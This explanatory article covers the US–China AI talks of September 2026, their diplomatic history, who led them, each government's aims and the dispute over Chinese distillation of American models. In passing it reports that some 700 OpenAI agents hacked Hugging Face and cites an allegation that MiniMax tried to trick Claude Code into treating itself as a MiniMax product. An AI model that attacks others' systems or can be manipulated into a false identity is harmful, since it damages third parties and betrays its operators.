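# The US–China AI safety talks of September 2026 and their outcome

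## Background: earlier US–China talks on AI

The United States and China held official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) risks on 20 September 2026 in New York, not Beijing as earlier reported. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism", under which each government would alert the other to AI incidents that could affect national security. Within a week, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

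Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the proposal to reporters that evening, after talks with the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). The White House published its announcement on 25 September and China's State Council published its own on 26 September, at the end of a state visit by President Xi Jinping. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets the two texts side by side, and they match almost clause for clause except in the Dialogue's name. President Donald Trump dislikes the term AI and calls the technology "super intelligence", so Washington uses the name U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while Beijing uses China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

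American officials who want such talks mostly want to discuss frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Chinese developers have released many of theirs this way. Closed-weight models are available only through their developer's service. Chinese officials have tended to raise export controls, the US rules that limit which advanced chips and related technology companies may sell to China. The two governments had already tried once to discuss both subjects together, in 2024, and the talks went badly.

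### The agreement of November 2023

President Joe Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country house in Woodside, south of San Francisco. They agreed to establish government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). The White House's published summary of the meeting, archived by the American Presidency Project, states that the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and to improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks".

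Neither government explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement a modest result and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one. Such differences matter because the two governments usually publish separate readouts and no joint text, so outsiders have to work out what was agreed from where the readouts overlap.

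Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had privately accepted that AI called for some cooperation, and had authorised it (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But he thought their urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and that they expected a long process.

### Geneva, May 2024

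Officials met six months later, on 14 May 2024, for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. The Japan Times (2024) counted about nine from each side and called it the first government discussion of AI between the two countries. (The coffee machine broke.)

The leaders of the American delegation were Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent representatives. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His delegation included officials from the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

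Afterwards each government published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive". It said that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Watson did not specify the misuse, but Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took it to refer to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, the usual complaints of US officials.

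The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated in full, also used the word "constructively". China wanted the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI, and it sternly protested US "restrictions and pressure" in the field. Both governments acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and recommitted to what their leaders had agreed in California. They agreed on nothing new, and neither account gave a date for another meeting.

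Most accounts of what went wrong start from a mismatch between the delegations. According to Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted (*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). The obvious bargain was "chips for safety", a trade of looser export controls for Chinese safety commitments, but by Singer's account it failed in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame the pairing of political with technical people, and advise both governments to send senior officials and real experts together next time.

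Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account. They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated the worry about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which it saw as another attempt to hold China back.

Two Americans who worked on the talks disagree about whether the Chinese officials were as uninterested in AI risks, or as ignorant of them, as they claimed. Sullivan thinks they largely were. He says the Chinese leadership was much less preoccupied than Americans were with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can), and so found talk of losing control of such a system abstract. He says they also suspected that any American proposal to limit a capability was "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts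 the officials' claims. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely, and that several heads of Chinese laboratories have complained openly of lacking the computing power to keep up at the frontier. If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger should persuade the Chinese government to negotiate, but that evidence might not be enough if, as Remler suspects, the indifference was partly a bargaining position.

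A third diagnosis partly conflicts with Singer's. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that both governments, including the American one, staffed the channel with generalist diplomats and security officials, and that neither had an institution with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The participant lists give only agencies and a few names, so they do not quite settle who is right. They do show that security and diplomatic officials led the American side and that China sent four bodies with domestic responsibility for technology. "Foreign policy experts" therefore describes the leaders of the Chinese team better than the team as a whole. China's Foreign Ministry put Yang's office, which manages relations with the United States, in charge rather than its separate arms control department.

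### Why no second round followed

A bad first meeting does not by itself explain the lack of a second, because the two governments agreed to hold one. Sullivan travelled to Beijing on 27 August 2024 for two days of talks with Wang Yi, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) lists a second round of AI talks among the results, to take place "at an appropriate time". Nobody found the time. Biden had under five months left in office, and a Chinese leadership that saw AI diplomacy as a slow process had little reason to hurry for an outgoing president. (That last part is inference; neither government gave a reason.)

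The dialogue did not resume after the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue it, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". He described their view of AI as far more laissez-faire. Center had co-led the US delegation in Geneva as State Department envoy, and that post did not survive the change of administration either. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote in its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but officials did not meet until that September, in New York.

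### The Lima statement of November 2024

The Biden years left one concrete result. At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A Reuters report in Dawn said that China's official summary echoed the point. Sullivan told reporters the same day that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The American readout also called for care and prudence in developing military AI.

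The sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, though he concedes that hardly anyone wants to hand such weapons to a machine. Chinese officials were wary of American risk-reduction proposals in general. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China distanced itself somewhat from its partner by accepting it.

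The negotiation over the statement lasted more than a year and ended in November 2024, so it must have begun before the Geneva dialogue, at about the time of the Woodside summit or earlier. Geneva may have helped, but it was not the origin of the statement, as is commonly claimed, including in Concordia AI's newsletter. Sullivan says only that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results but identified areas of risk that needed more work.

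The statement is also narrower than some later descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to fire, while command and control also includes early-warning sensors, communications and the software that sorts incoming data for a commander. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in those wider systems is unrealistic and would rather have the governments work out specific red lines, according to Concordia AI's summary of his views. The leaders did not say what counts as human control, or how either country could check on the other. The sentence appears in the readouts and is not backed by a treaty. Asia Society's analysts still described it in June 2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

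### What "first" means in reports from 2026

The New York talks of September 2026 were not the first official US–China talks on AI, although a Fortune article, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026), called them the countries' "first AI dialogue" without qualification. Two years earlier, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan 2024) had correctly used nearly the same phrase for the Geneva talks.

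The September talks were the first on AI under the Trump administration. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them that way in July, following Reuters. They were also the first AI talks held within the trade consultation mechanism, the regular economic talks led by Bessent and He Lifeng, whose September round was the eighth. In their official announcements of 25 and 26 September, both governments wrote that they had established the Dialogue and that its "next exchange" would come in the autumn, so they seem to have counted New York, not Geneva, as the first exchange in a new series.

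### The officials in charge in 2026

A White House security official, a State Department envoy and a Foreign Ministry director-general led the talks in Geneva. Because the talks then moved into the trade mechanism, the leading figures in New York were economic officials, who were much more senior.

Bessent runs the US Treasury and leads the trade negotiations with China on Trump's authority. Asia Society's analysts credit him with a long-standing interest in AI but note that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in the subject, and that his small staff would have to coordinate many agencies that want to take part. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that Bessent had met the heads of large American banks about their exposure to AI-assisted attacks, and had then advised within the government that officials should review new models before release. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade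 Representative, joined him in New York. The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) describes Greer as Trump's top trade official.

He Lifeng, one of China's vice premiers, oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States, and is a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body of some two dozen people. AI policy belongs mainly to Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier. Ding sits on the Politburo's Standing Committee, the smaller group at the top, and so outranks He Lifeng. He coordinates the large state programmes in AI, semiconductors and data infrastructure through the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission.

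Three months before the New York talks, Asia Society's analysts concluded from this division of labour that the Chinese officials who negotiate with the United States may not control the institutions that would have to carry out an agreement. Bessent has a similar problem. The US government's main team for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, and its arrangements with the companies that build those models are voluntary.

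## How the September talks were planned

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

About a week before Trump's summit in China, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI discussions. According to Devdiscourse's *AI Diplomacy*, Bessent would lead for the United States, and China had not yet named anyone. When reporters asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed only that the two sides were in contact about the visit. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai took the answer to mean that diplomats on both sides were pushing AI as a key item, though it is weak evidence for that.

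Bessent and He Lifeng met in South Korea on 13 May, just before the summit, for trade talks that officials called "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to RTHK's *China, US hold 'candid' economic and trade talks* (2026). They were already the main working link between the governments, and would discuss AI in New York four months later.

In a CNBC interview on 14 May, Bessent gave the first account of what the summit might produce on AI. He said the delegations were discussing "guardrails" and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) linked the talks to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious flaws in software and prompted banks to rush to repair their networks.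 Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google's and OpenAI's models.

The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced AI industry. He doubted that there would be any discussion if China were ahead. He also said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world". That sounds as if he expected the United States to set the standard itself rather than negotiate it with China.

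Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on Air Force One on 15 May, "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which guardrails, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The two leaders signed nothing on AI, as The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* notes.

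China confirmed the talks on 19 May, when a reporter asked about them at the Foreign Ministry's daily briefing. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In Xinhua's report, Guo did not mention guardrails, a protocol or non-state actors. Bessent had described a protocol, Trump a possibility and Guo a dialogue, so the three accounts have in common only that officials would talk.

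Asia Society's analysts pointed out in June that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. They took this as an early sign that the American institutions were less ready. Bessent did, however, rank the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

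Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had also been in Beijing. In Singapore on 30 May, he said the two sides had agreed to keep discussing guardrails and described a "competing tension" between setting limits and keeping the American advantage (The Daily Signal's *Hegseth* (2026)). Semafor found that opinion in Washington on a channel with China did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details first. Others thought a dialogue could backfire.

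### The July report and the video call

Bessent said in May that meetings could begin "within the next four to eight weeks". China never confirmed that timetable. The eight weeks ended on 26 July at the latest, and no meeting had taken place by then.

On 21 July, Chen (2026) reported a later date for the talks in the Reuters article *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*. The talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to the United States on the 24th. Chen cited five people familiar with the matter, four of whom said Bessent would lead the American side. Three of the five said officials were still considering the agenda, the location and the other participants.

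One source said the Chinese authorities would deliberate for another month before deciding which ministries to send, and that they wanted real engagement and technical discussions from the Americans rather than political talks. According to Singer, it was the Americans who had wanted that in Geneva. Just before the May summit, Singer argued that much had changed since Geneva, citing Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that had built its own tests for extreme risks. An Anthropic co-founder described the lab's results as similar to Anthropic's.

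The report of what China wanted relies on one anonymous person, who spoke before Beijing had chosen its delegation. The delegation China eventually announced was for economic and trade talks, though China could have asked for technical talks and still sent trade officials. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Chen that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He thought officials might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

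Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng spoke by video for more than an hour on 30 July. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* describes the call as cordial and as preparation for Xi's visit. Bessent said he had pressed He on Chinese commitments over rare earths (metals needed for magnets and electronics) and American farm goods. They also discussed two new joint bodies from the May summit: a Board of Trade, to pick non-sensitive goods for lower tariffs, and a Board of Investment.

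He expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, according to the Chinese readout quoted in Transport Topics' *U.S.-China call lays groundwork for upcoming Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two sides agreed to "enhance communication, build mutual trust and dispel doubt". Neither Axios nor Transport Topics reported any discussion of the coming AI talks. This suggests that trade came first, but it is weak evidence that the three men avoided the AI talks, since governments choose what to publish about such calls.

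The call also came during a tense week for US–China relations. The Trump administration had just announced restrictions on foreign-made robots and power inverters, most of which come from China. A source familiar with the trade talks told Axios that China "has continued to escalate and cause chaos". Bessent, who was due to open the conversation about shared AI risks, had recently suggested that the United States could sanction Chinese AI firms over alleged theft of intellectual property.

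### The mid-September plan and the official denials

On 4 September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) gave a tentative date of mid-September, citing two people briefed on the preparations. It described the talks as the first of Trump's second term "devoted exclusively to AI". Bessent would lead the American side. He Lifeng, his protocol counterpart, could lead the Chinese side, but one source said that Beijing might consider alternatives such as Ding Xuexiang. The same source thought that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, might attend. Both sources warned that the agenda and participants could still change.

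Chen wrote that Reuters could not determine the location of the talks. Later summaries of the plan have put them in Beijing, a mistake that probably came from her story's Beijing dateline, which gives the place where the reporter filed the story.

Three sources told Chen that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result for the leaders' summit. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had been sounding out Chinese contacts on American proposals. He co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI between the two countries, in which private experts meet without government authority. In late August, officials and private experts also discussed guardrails at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing, according to the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who took part.

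Ministers had some contact too. Kratsios said he had a "great" meeting with Yin at a G20 gathering on innovation in North Carolina at the start of September. Bessent reported "limited" exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at a G20 finance meeting the same week. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* concluded that the talks had already begun unofficially, though Bessent's account of his own exchanges gives that conclusion little support.

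The American government did not confirm the plan, and its reported answers varied between versions of the Reuters story. In the version GDN Online published as *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, a White House official denied that any meeting on AI was "currently" planned for the middle of the month. In another version, the White House declined to comment, and Chen attributed the denial to a Treasury spokesperson, who said that no meeting was planned. In a third, the Treasury said that the two sides "may meet in October" about AI. The order in which Reuters published the three versions is unclear.

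Twelve days after the denial, Bessent discussed the coming AI talks on the record. The denial may still have been accurate at the time, since Chen's own sources called the date tentative and "currently" allowed for a later decision. The White House may also have meant a separate meeting on AI alone, which did not take place in mid-September, or it may not have wanted to raise expectations before Xi's visit. The October remark would fit a separate meeting, since both governments later announced a further exchange for the autumn. No official has publicly explained the discrepancy, and the simplest reading is that the governments had discussed a date but not yet settled on one.

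### The move to a weekend in New York

Press reports named New York as the venue from 16 September, four days before the talks. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that Bessent and He would meet there for several hours that weekend to discuss AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues. Sources told them that the agenda would stay flexible and that lower-ranking officials might continue into Monday. Bessent confirmed in a statement that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks".

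China's Commerce Ministry announced He's trip on 19 September, the day it began. According to China Daily's *Chinese vice-premier to lead delegation to US for trade talks* (2026), the ministry said He would lead a delegation to the United States until the 23rd for economic and trade talks. The ministry did not mention AI. This is a little surprising if Chinese officials regarded the AI talks as a major result for the summit, but the Commerce Ministry handles trade and may simply have announced its own part of the trip.

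The talks took place the next day at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, and The Straits Times had expected them to last all day. Afterwards, Bessent said the officials had concentrated on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). He also said they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026).

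| | Plan reported on 21 July | Plan reported on 4 September | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September, probably before Xi's visit on the 24th | Mid-September, tentative | Sunday 20 September |
| Place | Undecided | Not known | JPMorgan Chase headquarters, New York |
| American lead | Bessent | Bessent | Bessent, with Greer |
| Chinese lead | Undecided | He Lifeng, possibly Ding Xuexiang | He Lifeng |
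| Format | Talks on AI | Talks on AI alone | AI and trade in one round of talks |

The early reports were largely accurate about the date and Bessent, but the format changed. Chen's sources had described a meeting about AI alone, and by 16 September AI was one of several subjects in a trade round. No official or named source had given a location before New York, so there is no documented change of venue.

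Curi and Caputo's sources did not explain the choice, saying only that the meetings would build on earlier rounds in cities around the world, so the reasons have to be inferred. Convenience was probably a large part of it. He Lifeng was already coming to the United States to prepare for the summit of 24 September, and Bessent led the American side on both subjects. A separate AI meeting would have needed another delegation, and possibly another trip, in the officials' busiest fortnight of the year. Timing probably mattered too, because Beijing wanted something on AI ready for the summit and a meeting in October would have come too late.

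The governments may instead have failed to agree on a full AI delegation in time and so used the people who were already meeting. China was still choosing its ministries in late July, and on 4 September Chen's sources were still unsure who would lead. This explanation and convenience would account for the change of format equally well, and the published evidence does not show which is correct.

Because the talks combined AI with rare earths and tariffs, officials had to divide their time between AI and two subjects on which both governments had urgent complaints. The combination also meant that the two most senior economic negotiators discussed AI four days before their leaders met.

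### Why the Treasury led

A senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that it made sense for Bessent to lead the talks because he and Greer "are the point guys on China". The administration thus based its choice more on the country involved than on the technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led prominent AI discussions at the G20 earlier that month, but Bessent still led the talks with China.

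The choice also followed from the history of the dialogue, which had grown out of the trade negotiations, as Asia Society's analysts note. Bessent and He had met regularly for a year and a half to discuss tariffs, rare earths and TikTok, and their meetings had produced the truce that made Trump's visit to Beijing possible. If the Wall Street Journal's early report was right, the administration had settled on Bessent before the two presidents agreed to hold talks.

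Bessent also had some relevant experience. He told CNBC that his department had been working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed the weaknesses that models like Mythos could find, and that it planned to do the same with smaller banks. He had helped to ease tensions between the administration and Anthropic after the company fell out with the Pentagon. Curi and Caputo's sources said that private companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him. This background qualified him well to discuss AI-assisted attacks on banks, but was less obviously useful for discussing how to test a model for biological risks or keep a model under control.

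That gap is at the centre of the case against the Treasury, along with the small staff and short history in AI that Asia Society's analysts pointed out. They did not argue that Bessent should stand aside, however, and they found fault with most of the alternatives:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had made a strong bid to lead on frontier models at home. Its work is mainly the defence of networks, which is too narrow.
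- The National Security Agency has real expertise, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for a first conversation with China.
- The State Department's arms control bureau would suit talks on strategic stability. Its methods might not work for the testing and release of commercial products.
- Kratsios's office had concentrated on promoting AI and had apparently given little effort to governing frontier models.

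The Commerce Department's testing team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was the one body the analysts thought any serious effort would have to include, but it was in poor shape to lead one. The White House had pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. It also had no power to decide whether a company released a model. The Treasury therefore won the lead role partly by default. It had access to the president and a working relationship with the Chinese side, and no rival had both of these as well as the technical skill.

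A trade channel carries the risk that negotiators will exchange safety commitments for commercial concessions. Singer had urged the United States in May to reject any new "chips for safety" bargain. Having the same two officials handle both subjects made such a bargain easier to propose, but Bessent could not have delivered it alone. When CNBC asked him about reports that Washington had cleared Chinese companies to buy the H200, a powerful AI chip made by the American firm Nvidia, he said that he knew nothing of the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions.

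Beijing probably chose He Lifeng partly because the Americans had chosen Bessent. The two men were equals in protocol, and He Lifeng already ran the trade talks. Ding Xuexiang was in charge of AI policy but outranked them both, so sending him would have meant a more senior delegation than the Americans had offered. Beijing gave no reason for its choice, so this explanation is inferred from the Chinese officials' positions.

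## What each government wanted from the talks

### The American position

Bessent described the American aims in a statement to Axios on 16 September. He said the United States was still the leader in AI and was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks and "bifurcation of our two systems". Curi and Caputo reported that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models.

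Bessent explained none of these terms. The shared risks were probably those he had talked about since May, especially criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models. "Bifurcation" is harder to interpret. In trade policy it usually means a split into two technological camps with separate standards, suppliers and customers. Bessent may instead have meant two sets of safety rules, under which a company in one country could release a model that the other country thought too dangerous. He had told Fox Business Network on 21 July that models needed to meet the same standards, according to Reuters' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). That slightly favours the interpretation about safety rules.

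He included both open-weight and closed models, which mattered because so many Chinese models are open-weight. Talks on closed models alone would have been mostly about American products. Open-weight models also raise a separate problem, since a developer cannot recall one after people have downloaded it.

The most specific American idea to reach the press concerned cyberattacks. An anonymous source quoted in Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) said the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring attacks directed by AI. It had floated asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes such an attack in July, when some 700 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own)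 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Self-policing would have needed no new law or inspectors, which suited an administration that in July was still discussing voluntary standards with American companies and had announced no regulation. But it would have been hard for the companies. To warn a Chinese competitor about an attack, an American developer might have had to describe what its own model could do, and the US government was accusing some of those competitors of theft.

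Trump ruled out a slowdown. When a reporter asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI, and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. The next day he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026). Bessent could therefore offer alerts, information and perhaps common standards, but no limit on how fast American companies developed their models.

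### The Chinese position

Guo Jiakun, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told reporters on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development of AI "for good and for all" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). Guo was answering a question about an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, not about the coming talks, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of what China wanted from them.

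But they were consistent with what Chinese officials had been saying all summer. On 5 June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi spoke about building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

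When Chinese officials talk about governance, they mean access to AI as well as its dangers, so they include American restrictions. Lim and Kok note that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. The controls on advanced chips were the obvious example, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that officials kept them out of the New York meeting. China also had something to lose, because the US government, to avoid raising tensions, had held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

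Chinese security officials worried about AI itself. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. A top security official, probably the same person, published an essay on 13 September accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

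In July, analysts gave Reuters a more practical list of Chinese priorities: Mythos, how the United States would control the release of later frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. The general public could not use Mythos at the time, so technical talks were one of the few ways for Chinese officials to learn what it could do, which may be why they reportedly asked for them. Chinese authorities were also considering curbs on foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models. This is some evidence that they took the hacking risk seriously and were not only bargaining over chips.

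### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers send the stronger model many questions, keep the useful answers, and train the weaker model to produce similar ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method saves computing power because a team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it.

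The student model does not gain all of the teacher's abilities, and its developers still need chips, but distillation lets them copy particular skills cheaply. This weakens export controls, because a company that cannot buy enough chips to develop a skill itself may be able to buy examples of it instead.

The practice is common worldwide and not illegal, but OpenAI's terms of use restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission. American officials also see a military risk. In August, Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents to show that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in this way.

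The dispute escalated in the second half of July. On 21 July Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, presumably meaning recognisable traces of their output. That week a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build its Kimi K3, and Bessent threatened sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It accused the United States of double standards and "artificial intelligence hegemonism", according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026).

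Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

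On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the American accusation formal in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies conceded that distillation is a legitimate technique, but alleged that these companies had used it maliciously since at least late 2024, extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) through millions of requests. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

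The agencies were most specific about DeepSeek and Moonshot. They said DeepSeek had distilled American models to train its R1 and V3 models, and that its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data. They alleged that Moonshot had used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. They also said MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

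Much of the alleged misconduct involved concealment. American developers block or restrict access from China, and the agencies said the companies got around this through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that forward requests and hide their origin. The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and switched routes automatically when an American developer blocked one.

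Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They date DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it distilled. OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, well after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The general charge still holds, since Chinese researchers describe distilling American models in their own papers, but the error makes the details about each company less reliable.

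The claim that the Chinese government was aware of distillation does not imply that it directed companies to do it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that officials encourage distillation, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers and others, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

Mao Ning rejected the accusation the next day. She attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and told the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). In the same answer she said the two countries, as major AI powers, should step up cooperation, so the ministry did not treat the accusation as a reason to call off the talks.

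Distillation's contribution to China's AI progress is still disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The volume of data does not settle the question, because although billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions developers use to train a large model from scratch, a few thousand well-chosen examples late in training can teach it a lot. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the American data.

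The US government has good reason to press for a ban in any talks if American officials are right that a ban that worked would slow Chinese developers considerably. But if the two people close to the developers are right, American negotiators would spend a lot of effort on a ban that left most of China's progress untouched.

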